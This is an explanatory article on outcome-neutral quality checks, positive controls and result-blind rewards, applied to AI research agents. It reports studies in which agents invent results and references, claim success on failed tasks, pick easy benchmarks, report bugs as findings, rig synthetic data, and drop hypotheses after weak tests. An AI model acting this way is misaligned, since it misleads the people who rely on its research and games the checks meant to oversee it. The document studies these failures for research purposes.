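# Outcome-neutral quality criteria and positive controls: how to stop rewarding cheap null results

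## Background: null results, Registered Reports and result-blind rewards

Outcome-neutral quality criteria are checks that researchers fix before an experiment to show, whatever the result, whether the experiment could have detected the effect being studied. One such check is a positive control, a case with a known effect that a working experiment should detect. Some journals accept papers before the data exist, and they ask for checks of this kind because they could otherwise have to publish studies too small or too faulty to detect anything. The same problem arises when the researcher is an AI system that earns the same reward for every result.

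### What a hypothesis test can get wrong

A researcher might suspect that a language model gets better at arithmetic when its instructions include a worked example. To test this, they give the model 50 problems with the old instructions and 50 other problems with the new ones, and count the right answers. Even if the worked example does nothing, the two counts will rarely be equal, because one set of problems will happen to be a little easier. A hypothesis test allows for this by assuming that there is no effect (the null hypothesis) and computing how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. That frequency is the p-value. If it falls below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, the researcher declares an effect.

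The procedure can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a finding of an effect that doesn't exist, and the threshold, called alpha, is how often this happens when there is no effect. A false negative is a real effect that the test misses. Its rate, called beta, depends on how large the effect is and how much data the researcher collects. Power is one minus beta, the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. Researchers can set alpha directly, but increasing power mostly requires collecting more data.

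Suppose the worked example raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 70%. With 50 problems under each set of instructions, the standard approximation gives a power of about 18%, so the experiment will miss the improvement more than four times in five. With 500 problems under each, power rises to about 91%. When the small experiment does detect the improvement, it overestimates its size, because the observed gap has to be nearly 20 points, about twice the true effect, to pass the 5% threshold.

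### Four ways to find nothing

Suppose the small experiment yields 30 correct answers out of 50 under the old instructions and 32 out of 50 under the new, with a p-value of about 0.68. This is a null result, meaning that the test did not find the predicted effect. A null result can have at least four causes.

The worked example may not help. Most people choose this interpretation, and it is the only one that answers the question.

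It may help, but the experiment had too few data to show it. Given a power of 18%, nobody should be surprised.

The implementation may be broken. For instance, a bug in the script might drop the worked example before the text reaches the model, so that the model answers all 100 problems under identical instructions. Testing ten thousand problems wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between two identical conditions.

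Or the conditions may leave the effect no room to show. Imagine that about 60% of the problems are so easy that the model always solves them, and the rest so hard that it never does. No change of instructions could move the score, although a set of problems of middling difficulty might have shown a clear gain. (When nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all wrong, the problem is easier to spot, because the scores sit close to 100% or to zero.)

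All four can produce the same row in a results table: 60%, 64%, p = 0.68. Neither a reader nor a scoring program can tell them apart from the table alone. Henderson and Chambers (2022) explain in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* that outcome-neutral checks let authors and reviewers see that the study worked as intended, so that nobody can attribute a negative result to a failed manipulation (the manipulation is whatever the experimenter changed on purpose).

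Null results therefore differ greatly in value. A null is cheap if the experiment had little chance of finding the effect even if it exists, and informative if the experiment was shown able to detect an effect of the size that matters. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives an example near the informative end. It describes attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 published papers. The replication teams had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original one, and 151 of the claims (55.1%) held up. Too little data is a poor explanation for most of the 123 failures, though the replications could still have missed effects much smaller than those originally reported.

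### Publication bias and the journals' remedy

For most of the history of the social and medical sciences, the worry was publication bias. Journals preferred studies that found something, and null results of every quality often went unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a count of antidepressant trials in which 98% of the positive trials were published, but only 48% of the negative ones. Such a count requires a list of the studies that were started, which public registries provide for drug trials. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes making studies visible, whether or not they obtain positive results, as perhaps the main function of a registry.

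Publication bias also changes what researchers do before they submit a paper. If journals publish only positive results, researchers have a motive to try several analyses and report the one that passes the significance threshold (p-hacking), or to rewrite the hypothesis afterwards to fit the results. Preregistration is a defence against this. Researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan in a public, time-stamped record before seeing the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. But the motive remains if reviewers and editors still prefer positive findings. *The Results-Blind Review Track*, the guide to Registered Reports at the Journal of Experimental Political Science (JEPS), acknowledges that preregistration makes research more credible but does not change how reviewers and editors evaluate it.

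Journals review a Registered Report in two stages. At Stage 1, the authors submit their question, hypotheses and methods before collecting any data, and if the reviewers are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. After the study, at Stage 2, reviewers check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the data. A failed hypothesis is not grounds for rejection at either stage, though a paper can still be rejected if the study fails its agreed quality checks.

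*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports that psychology journals had published by late 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, found by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports. *Preregistration in practice*, a later comparison of psychology studies, sets these figures beside two other comparisons that group Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. The gaps there are narrower, at 79% against 64% and 66% against 48%. One would expect narrower gaps if the promise of publication has a larger effect than preregistration, but the samples differ too much to settle the question.

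Some arithmetic shows why 96% is an odd number. The share of tests that come out positive should be

share positive = (share of hypotheses that are true × power) + (share that are false × alpha).

Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, the share of positive results could not exceed the average power. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* applies this check to research on people's tendency to believe statements they have encountered before. Of 129 studies that reported the relevant statistics, 124 (again 96%) claimed the effect. That rate would require an average power of 96%, but estimates for psychology as a whole are below 50% and perhaps as low as 35%. Many null results must be missing from such a literature or have been changed into positive ones before publication.

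The 44% is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because authors weren't randomly assigned to a format. Authors who know that a journal will publish their paper whatever the result may submit riskier ideas, many early Registered Reports were replications of findings already in doubt, and the format may attract researchers who were already careful. The formula can also produce 44% in more than one way. If half the hypotheses were true and average power was 83%, about 44% of tests would be positive. The rate would be about the same if 90% were true and average power was only 48%. Most of the nulls would be correct in the first case and misses in the second. The rate of null results therefore shows that a filter has gone, but not whether the nulls are reliable.

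An older case comes closer to isolating the filter. From 1976 to 1992, a parapsychology journal accepted some papers on their plans alone. *Registered reports*, an analysis of the journal's papers, found significant results for 8.4% of the 131 hypotheses in those papers, compared with 28.4% of the 232 hypotheses in its ordinary papers. If telepathy and mind over matter do not exist, all of these hypotheses are false and about 5% should be significant by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the early Registered Reports, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes 5%, while the interval for the ordinary papers starts at 21.5%.

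### Research agents and the idea of a result-blind reward

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments with little or no human help. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain that these agents are usually built from a large language model and software that lets it search the literature, run code, criticise its drafts and keep notes from one step to the next. They doubt that such systems can yet do natural science unaided, because physical experiments give slow and partial results. Research agents now do much of their work in machine learning, where the whole experiment runs on a computer.

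Reward can shape an agent's behaviour both in training and in use. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. In use, the system may produce several candidate studies and keep the one with the highest score. Both processes make whatever raises the score more common, including behaviour the designers never meant to reward, even without any intention to deceive.

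So it matters what the score depends on. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, sort the signals that developers now use into four families: whether the agent completed the task, whether the expected files exist, whether the code passes its tests, and whether another language model rates the write-up highly. A study can do well on all of these and still be worthless. In their example, the agent writes a correct accuracy measure but computes it on the wrong portion of the data. This passes every software test and yields an invalid result. Their preprint leaves open whether agents learn to exploit such gaps during training.

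*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes another risk of including results in the score. The reward function in an AI scientist system typically judges design, code and results together, and if it has repeated access to performance on the test data, it can favor studies that merely look good on that data. The paper also tests how these systems choose benchmarks, the standard problem sets used to evaluate a method. The experimenters gave The AI Scientist v2 a list of twenty benchmarks in five tiers of difficulty, with uninformative names. Without further information, 18.0% of its choices fell in the easiest tier, about what chance would give. When the list also included the best known score on each benchmark, which is a clue to how easy it is, the figure rose to 47.1%. A second system, Agent Laboratory, showed no such preference and mostly chose the first four benchmarks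 on the list.

Agents also overclaim in plainer ways. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes agents that build on one another's papers, reports that some of the papers contained realistic-looking numbers that no experiment had produced, and suggests that the reward function probably favored papers with higher reported scores. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a write-up of four attempted projects of which three failed, lists among the recurring faults "overexcitement", in which models declare success despite obvious failure.

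A result-blind reward is pay or training reward that does not depend on whether the hypothesis was supported. It applies the principle of Registered Reports to the agent. If a supported hypothesis earns *a* points and a null result earns *b*, an agent can gain *a* − *b* by misreporting a null result as a success or by picking an easy benchmark to be sure of a win. Setting *a* equal to *b* reduces that gain to zero, so there is no need to catch each trick separately.

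The published proposals closest to this idea mostly concern registration and publication, not the training signal. Bisht and colleagues want AI scientists to register every hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins, which would take an AI one extra software call. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also proposes payment. Institutions would register their agents' research proposals and earn fees when others use the findings, including negative ones. A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, proposes guaranteed publication for registered safety experiments, whatever the results. The evidence from journals concerns people whose careers are at stake, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model in training. Rewarding null and positive results equally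 might also leave a model's existing habits in place. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI scientists learn from a literature that has already lost most of its failures, and proposes a database of null results that records the hypothesis, protocol, outcome and effect size of each. It holds that a null result is useful information for an AI scientist if it is well specified.

Not all agents overclaim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents working on open research questions, with researchers reading the raw model calls and code afterward. Seven of eleven people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The researchers were surprised to find that the agents started with marketable claims and "diligently retired them in favor of negative results". But some of their collaborators argued that settling on a negative result too early is itself something like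 reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The researchers had reserved that term for papers that trick the verifier into a high score with an attractive but unsupported finding, a definition that excludes settling early on a null result.

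## Why a reward that ignores results pays for weak experiments

An agent that settles early on a null result does less work and, if the reward ignores results, loses none of its reward. A short calculation shows how strong this incentive is and what the buyer of the research gets for the money.

### The payoff without checks

Suppose a buyer (a laboratory, a funder or the designer of a training program) pays an agent a reward R for any completed study. The study costs the agent c in effort, which may stand for money, computing time or the number of steps it takes. The agent's payoff is

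payoff = R − c.

R is the same for every study, so the agent can raise its payoff only by lowering c. Suppose R is 1 and the agent chooses between a cheap study that costs 0.1 and an adequate one that costs 0.5. The agent nets 0.9 from the cheap study and 0.5 from the adequate one. Paying more doesn't change the choice. If the buyer doubles R, the payoffs become 1.9 and 1.5, and the cheap study is still ahead by 0.4, the difference in cost.

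The advantage of weak studies grows if the agent has a fixed amount of effort and can run as many studies as it likes. With ten units of effort, it can run 100 weak studies for a total reward of 100, or 20 adequate ones for a total reward of 20.

Economists who study contracts of this kind usually tie the reward to the result. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), the agent pays C to run a trial and receives R only if the evidence leads the other party to approve its product. Its expected profit is R times the probability of approval, minus C. If the product works, that probability is the power of the test. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the agent chooses the size of its trial by weighing the expected benefit against the cost of each extra sample. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) also makes the reward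 depend on the data.

Contracts like these create the motive to inflate results, but they also give the agent a reason to run an experiment that can detect a real effect. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, the cheap study has 20% power, the adequate one has 95%, and alpha is 5%. The cheap study will be significant 12.5% of the time and the adequate one 50%. If the buyer pays 2 for a significant result and nothing for a null, the cheap study earns an average of 0.15 after costs and the adequate one 0.50. A reward that ignores results removes the motive to inflate them, but it also removes this incentive to pay for more power.

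*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) uses a payoff very close to R − c, the probability of publication minus the cost of the research design. It considers a journal that decides on the design alone. Researchers then gain nothing by manipulating their results, but Jagadeesan and Viviano judge the rule wasteful because it directs readers' limited attention to findings that would not affect any decision. Their journal can still see the design and reject a bad one. The simple reward above depends on neither the design nor the result, so researchers gain from running weak experiments.

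### What the buyer receives

The buyer wants to know how likely the effect is after a null result. This depends on the probability *p* that the effect existed before anyone ran the study, on alpha, and on beta, the chance of missing a real effect:

probability that the effect exists, given a null = (*p* × beta) / (*p* × beta + (1 − *p*) × (1 − alpha)).

With *p* at 0.5 and alpha at 0.05, a null from the cheap study (beta of 0.8) lowers the probability that the effect exists only from 50% to 46%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing. A null from the adequate study (beta of 0.05) lowers it to 5%. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* uses the complement of this figure, the probability that there is no effect given a null, which is called the negative predictive value. It is 54% for the cheap study and 95% for the adequate one.

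The contribution of the experiment is easier to see in odds. A null multiplies the odds that there is no effect by

Bayes factor = (1 − alpha) / beta,

and the prior plays no part in this number.

| Power | Bayes factor for a null | Chance of an effect, from 50% | Chance of an effect, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (broken experiment) | 1.0 | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 46% | 77% |
| 80% | 4.8 | 17% | 46% |
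| 95% | 19.0 | 5% | 17% |

The first row covers cases like the script that drops the worked example, where the test comes out significant 5% of the time whether or not worked examples help. *Power-up*, a reanalysis of neuroscience studies, points out that when a treatment truly does nothing, "power" equals the false positive rate at any sample size. With a bug like this one, the same is true even when the effect is real. The Bayes factor is 1, so the buyer has paid full price for a result that carries no information.

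It would take about 17 independent nulls from the cheap study to match one from the adequate study, so a buyer who pays per study would pay 17 times as much for the same evidence. No number of nulls from the broken experiment would match it, because each one multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Low power also weakens positive results, though less severely than null ones. According to *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015), a significant finding multiplies the odds in favor of the effect by power divided by alpha. For the low-powered study that factor is 4, a modest but real update, while a null result multiplies the odds against the effect by 1.2.

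All of this assumes the buyer knows beta. *Dealing with the positive publication bias* compares a null result to a negative result from a diagnostic test, which cannot rule out a disease if the test often misses it. It also cites a finding that only 30% of negative studies in prominent medical journals reported a power or sample size calculation. A buyer who mistakes the cheap study for the adequate one will put the chance of an effect at 5% when it is 46%. The figures also apply only to the effect size used to compute the power, so a reader needs to know that size too, as *Replication of null results* points out.

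### Models in which positive findings pay

Most models of scientific incentives address the older problem of journals rewarding positive findings. They also predict small studies, even though power helps a researcher get a positive finding, because a fixed budget covers more studies when each is small. In the example above, 10 units of effort produce 12.5 significant results from small studies (2.5 of them false) but only 10 from adequate ones (0.5 of them false). Small studies therefore bring 1.25 times as much reward as adequate ones, compared with 5 times as much under the result-blind reward.

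*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models a researcher who can collect 2,000 observations in all and gives up the equivalent of 20 to set up each study. Editors publish exploratory studies only if the results are significant, and they favor larger samples. Novel findings bring extra career credit. In the model, the best career strategy is to put most of the effort into exploratory studies with 10% to 40% power, and about half of the resulting publications are wrong. False positives account for much of this strategy's appeal. If they didn't benefit the researcher, the best sample size would be four times as large.

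Higginson and Munafò don't model rewards that ignore results, but their formula for the number of exploratory publications can be adapted to do so. The formula includes the probability of a significant result as a factor, and setting that factor to 1 makes every result count. With a moderate effect, a fifth of hypotheses true and a standard test, this change reduces the sample size that maximizes exploratory publications from about 20 subjects per group to about 9, and power drops from roughly 25% to about 15%. Only the resources needed to set up each study and editors' preference for larger samples keep the sample from shrinking further.

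Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, reach a similar diagnosis without assuming that scientists calculate what will benefit them. They simulate 100 laboratories that put different amounts of effort into rigor. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Occasionally an old laboratory closes, and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with a high accumulated payoff, which comes mostly from publications. When they held statistical power at 80% and let effort vary, effort declined and false discoveries increased. Making half of all studies replications slowed the decline but did not stop it, even though a failed replication reduced the original laboratory's payoff by 100 times what the finding had added. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written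 description and found a coding error that affected how often laboratories replicated earlier work, but the main conclusion still held. Reinforcement learning is more like this process than like a calculating scientist, because it also makes whatever scored well more common.

A result-blind reward would reduce the advantage of careless laboratories but not remove it. Smaldino and McElreath compare a careful laboratory, with a false positive rate of 5%, to a careless one with a rate of 20% that starts about 22% more studies. If one new hypothesis in ten is true and only positive results count, the careless laboratory publishes about 2.5 times as much new work as the careful one. If every study counts equally, its lead shrinks to 22%, which is still enough for selection to keep favoring carelessness. Smaldino and McElreath think their conclusion holds if either negative results are harder to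 publish or lower effort raises output. A result-blind reward addresses only the first condition.

So a result-blind reward makes matters worse in one model and better in the other, because the shortcuts have different effects. Higginson and Munafò's researcher saves effort by shrinking the sample, which loses true positives, and a reward for positive findings at least penalizes that loss. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories save effort in ways that create false positives, and a reward for positive findings adds to the benefit of taking those shortcuts. An agent can take both kinds of shortcut. A result-blind reward would probably discourage the ones that inflate effects but not the ones that hide them.

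In a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) varied how often negative results are published. They found that, unless funders reward rigor directly, publishing negative results improves research only if they count about as much as positive ones. This supports equal reward, but the model fixes power at 80% and lets laboratories be rigorous without producing less, so null results from weak, low-effort experiments cannot arise in it. Their funding results bear more directly on the problem. A lottery that only excluded laboratories with false positive rates of 30% or more cut false discoveries by 60% in many of the conditions they tried.

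### When researchers want a null

A result-blind reward gives an agent no reason to prefer null results for their own sake. They are a by-product of experiments that take little effort. In some settings, though, researchers do want non-significant results, and their behavior is a useful warning.

Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) studied one such setting in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*. Biologists who randomly assign animals to treatment and control groups often test whether the groups happened to differ beforehand, for instance in body size. A significant difference is a problem because it could explain the experiment's result. With honest reporting, chance alone should produce one in at least 5% of articles. Only 4 of 250 behavioral ecology articles (1.6%) reported one, when 12 or 13 would be expected.

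Authors may produce such a shortage by leaving out the unwelcome tests (selective reporting) or by adjusting the data until the difference stops being significant, which Chuard and colleagues call reverse p-hacking. If authors adjusted the data a little at a time and stopped as soon as the p-value passed 0.05, values just above that threshold should be unusually common, but they were rare. Chuard and colleagues therefore regard selective reporting as the simplest explanation, though they can't exclude reverse p-hacking. They also counted up to 371 studies that had measured such a variable but reported no test of it.

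These tests were quality checks, and the authors seem to have reported them mainly when they passed. Financial incentives can have a similar effect. Some clinical trials are designed to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, and careless conduct in these trials can favor the sponsor.

### If computing costs the agent nothing

The model assumes that a better experiment costs the agent more. This is true for a laboratory that pays for each participant. But an AI system doesn't pay its own computing bill, so running 10,000 test problems may cost it no more than running 50, unless its designers charge it for computation or limit how much it can use. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* considers a related objection.

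According to a 2026 paper, the low cost of an experiment makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and keep the one they like. This answers critics who see little use in preregistering an experiment that takes a dollar and 30 seconds. The paper concerns experiments that people run on AI agents, but its premise also applies here. When data are nearly free, small samples are no longer the main worry.

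Debugging is different because the agent has to reread its code, inspect what actually reached the model and rerun parts of the study, all of which use steps, and steps are usually limited. Suppose the adequate study's effort of 0.5 consists of 0.1 for a bare run, 0.2 for more data and 0.2 for checking the implementation. If more data took no effort, a large unchecked study would take 0.1 and leave a net reward of 0.9, while a large checked one would take 0.3 and leave 0.7. The agent would then have no reason to skimp on data, but it would still gain 0.2 by skipping the checks. It would fix a bug that crashes the script, because a crashed study earns nothing, but a bug that leaves plausible numbers in the output file wouldn't reduce its reward.

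The buyer may end up more misled than before. Let *q* be the probability that an unchecked experiment contains a silent fault that wipes out the effect. Even with unlimited data, the test will then miss a real effect with probability *q* × (1 − alpha), and the Bayes factor for a null becomes

(1 − alpha) / (*q* × (1 − alpha)) = 1 / *q*.

If three in ten unchecked experiments have such a fault, no amount of data can push the Bayes factor above 3.3, even though a power calculation based on sample size alone would come out near 100%. A buyer who began at 50% should still put the chance of an effect at 23% or more. The fault rate *q* would have to be about 5% or less to match the adequate study's Bayes factor of 19.

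Training can also favor weak experiments when the reward doesn't penalize effort. If a bare study finishes within the time limit 98% of the time and a thorough one 80% of the time, their expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.80, so training would favor the bare study. If thoroughness brought no penalty and no added risk of not finishing, the reward would favor neither, and the agent would follow its existing habits.

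### Reputation and curiosity

Human researchers behave better than R − c predicts. Center for Open Science's *initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 matched ordinary papers, using reviews by 353 researchers on 19 criteria. It found preliminary evidence that the Registered Reports were of higher quality, even though their authors knew the results would not affect publication. However, those authors had chosen the format and had to get their designs past reviewers first.

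*No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) studied an accounting journal's experiment with guaranteed publication, and its results fit the model better. Authors put more effort into planning and data gathering, which they had to promise to be accepted, and less into follow-up work once they knew the results. They seem to have put their effort where it still affected acceptance. Individual findings became more reproducible, but the articles became less thorough.

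Apart from the formal reward, a scientist may want to know the answer and may fear that colleagues will remember a sloppy study. But reputation is an imperfect safeguard, even among people. *Double blind vs. open review* (2020), a simulation of authors and reviewers, notes that researchers can build a superficially impressive record by sending out many low-effort papers. It suggests that hiring committees could counter this by giving more credit for effort.

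An agent in training may have neither safeguard. Its score for a study is typically set when the study ends, and a fault discovered a year later does not change it. A designer could delay part of the reward until others had repeated the work, but someone would have to repeat it, and Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. As for curiosity, a language model may have learned careful habits from scientific writing, but a reward for completion does not maintain those habits, and training can remove them if they slow the agent down.

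## How research agents arrive at uninformative null results

So far, the argument that a flat reward encourages weak experiments rests on arithmetic and on studies of people. Four studies from 2026 gave research agents realistic projects and examined their work in detail. Some of the agents' null results came from experiments with too little data, from broken code, or from data that could not have shown the effect.

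### Testing agents on questions with known answers

Two of the studies set questions that published papers have already answered and withhold the answer, which makes a missed effect easier to spot.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks built from papers on language model behavior and ten built from papers in neighboring fields. The agent receives a research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the original study's design or conclusion. In one task, the agent must determine how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage sits in a long text. The published finding is that accuracy is highest when the passage is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. An agent that reports no pattern has missed a documented effect.

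A language model scores each run by splitting the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and counting the matches. Even the strongest agent scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of the agent's claims that were right with the share of published claims it recovered. Scores also varied a lot between runs. Wang and colleagues traced most failures to planning the research and drawing conclusions, and fewer to writing or running the code. A low score doesn't always mean a false null, because the agent may have reported an incorrect pattern instead.

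*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on AutoResearchEval, a collection of 100 tasks in seven scientific fields. In each task, the agent learns what was known before a particular paper appeared and what remained puzzling, and has to continue the research from there. In 70 of the tasks, nothing tells the agent whether it is getting closer to the answer, while the other 30 supply a target score. Eight combinations of a model and its supporting software attempted each task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Experts read complete runs, including code, data and logs, and sorted what went wrong into 45 failure patterns. An AI judge then checked all 800 runs for these patterns. On 50 runs that the experts had also labeled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

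The judge had instructions to find 25 to 40 separate problems in every run, and it matched the average run to about 16 patterns. A judge with that quota will find fault with good work too, so the percentages are more useful for comparing patterns than as absolute rates. The individual cases are better evidence because they include quotes from the agents' own files.

### Experiments too small to work

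One AutoResearchEval agent, running the model MiniMax M3, tried to train a vision system that tells a robot how to grasp objects in a bin. The published method succeeds 82% to 91% of the time. The agent had planned more than it could compute, so it shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64, about 3,000 times fewer pixels, and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of the original 139. Its system failed on all 50 test bins. The agent listed these cuts as reasons for the gap but still concluded that the hypothesis was "falsified in its strong form". A system trained this way would probably have failed whether or not the method works, so the result has a Bayes factor close to 1, like that of the broken experiment.

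Unlike that agent, the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* were not short of computing power. The study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results as if they were conference submissions, a method it calls shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented GPUs.

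The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. It was trying to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behavior the model was not trained on, but dropped this claim when an early test gave a null result. The agent working on the tabular question considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals.

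Both agents mainly used small, hand-picked or synthetic data in these early tests. They also started with their most ambitious hypothesis and then moved to less ambitious ones, so each weak test eliminated the most interesting remaining idea.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so habit seems a likelier explanation for their small experiments than cost. In a rerun of the tabular question, an agent using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. The experiments were underpowered in all three runs, but three runs on two questions is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

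### Bugs reported as findings

Another AutoResearchEval agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, rebuilt a published method for telling the time of day from gene activity and tested it on artificial wave-shaped data. The program gave the same answer, about 11:30, for every sample. That was within two hours of the correct time for 16.7% of samples, the same rate as guessing (4 hours out of 24). A constant output at chance level almost always means there is a bug in the code, but the agent concluded that the method must depend on features of real biological data that smooth waves lack.

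A second case involves a unit error. A MiniMax M3 agent was studying whether voltage measurements can reveal different kinds of wear in a battery. It calculated that loss of material at the negative electrode would be detectable only once it reached 122%. A battery cannot lose more than 100% of its material, and the source paper had reported success, so the agent should have suspected a mistake. Instead, it called the result "a critical finding that contradicts the paper's optimistic claim". Fei and colleagues traced the figure to an error of a factor of ten. If nothing else was wrong, the true detection limit would be about 12%.

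Neither bug stopped the program. Crashes and other engineering faults account for only 7.9% of the failures the judge recorded, as one would expect if agents fix whatever prevents them from finishing. But that figure understates the number of bugs, because the taxonomy classifies both of these as poor reasoning.

### Synthetic data that decide the answer

Many of the agents generated their own data. This is often reasonable when real data are hard to obtain, but the agent then sets the size of the effect, sometimes unintentionally.

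The clearest case comes from a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent that studied how well models can recognize slip, as when an object slides in a gripper. It generated artificial slip signals with a program, trained several models on them and reported that the hypothesis was refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment, its models had reached 100%. The main difference was the slip amplitude, which was between 0.4 and 1.2 in the first version and about 0.15 in the final one. The final version also obscured the signal with considerable noise.

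In its discussion, the agent considered whether the synthetic data might be harder than real data, so that the experiment understated the achievable accuracy. It called this "plausible" but then dismissed it with three arguments. One relied on a pattern that the agent had itself built into the data. Another cited a perfect score on cases with no touch at all, which doesn't show how hard slip is to detect. The third compared two different types of model, which doesn't show how hard the data is either. The agent kept its verdict, and the run scored zero for agreement with the published conclusion.

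Fei and colleagues describe this null as engineered and classify it as confirmation bias. The files they quote don't show why the agent changed the amplitude, and it may have had a good reason. If every model scores 100%, the task is too easy to distinguish between them, and a careful researcher would also make it harder. The agent's mistake was to treat the outcome as evidence about slip. The models pass 85% with large amplitudes but not with small ones, so the agent's choice of amplitude determined the result. Only a measurement of real slip signals could have shown which amplitude was right.

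An agent running GLM-5.2 made a similar but clearer mistake. It tested whether a model benefits from a mechanism that combines text with another kind of data, but its data-generating program capped how much the text could contribute. In its own review, the agent noted that it might have built a dataset in which no model could gain much from combining the two. It still concluded that the mechanism was unnecessary and called the open question "refuted".

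A null result from synthetic data can be sound. An agent running Qwen3.7-Max found that transferring a model from one setting to another cut its score by 47%, then raised the concern that poor synthetic data might have caused the drop. The judge considered the negative result sound and the concern misplaced, because a separate analysis showed that the model relied on different features in the two settings. The agent in the slip experiment raised almost the same concern, and neither agent ran anything that could have settled it.

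### Honest papers with thin experiments

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 117 finished papers by three coding agents, Claude Code (with Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. The researchers would have learned little from the manuscripts alone, so they compared each one with its code, logs and results.

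| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Average experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Zhang and colleagues labelled papers "underpowered" without calculating power. They used the label for papers with a single small dataset, one model size or one random seed where the question called for more, and for papers that presented themselves as pilot studies. Agents may have run such small experiments partly because they were instructed to fix a random seed, and to cut seeds, models and datasets if the plan exceeded the time budget. More hardware made no consistent difference. When Codex repeated eight of the topics on much faster processors, its average review score fell slightly,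 from 4.51 to 4.26.

The three agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but couldn't carry them all out, and it often invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Codex planned the fewest and rarely misreported anything, but it often described its work as a pilot or feasibility study. Someone who cared only about avoiding inflated results would choose Codex, but about two in five of its experiments would be thin.

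Reviewers who see only the manuscript have trouble noticing this. An AI reviewer that reads nothing else gave the Claude Code papers an average of 5.45, slightly above its estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to a leading machine learning conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, the three agents' average scores dropped by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that manuscript-only review systematically favors honest but narrow framings. They think human reviewers would not count honesty about negative results as a strength, but both kinds of AI review gave credit for it.

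Their list of titles and scores allows a rough check of whether the manuscript-only reviewer favored or penalized null results. Three Claude Code papers have "negative" in the title, and the reviewer gave them an average of 5.97, compared with 5.45 for all Claude Code papers. The five such papers by Codex averaged 4.94, compared with 4.93 for all Codex papers. Eight papers are too few to establish a bonus for null results, but there is no sign of a penalty. A developer who trained agents on scores like these might therefore unintentionally create something close to a result-blind reward.

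The agents' instructions also favored negative results. They described negative results with good analysis as valuable and warned that an experiment that cannot produce a negative result is uninformative. The planning instructions did not include a similar warning about experiments that cannot produce a positive result.

### What the agents did after a null result

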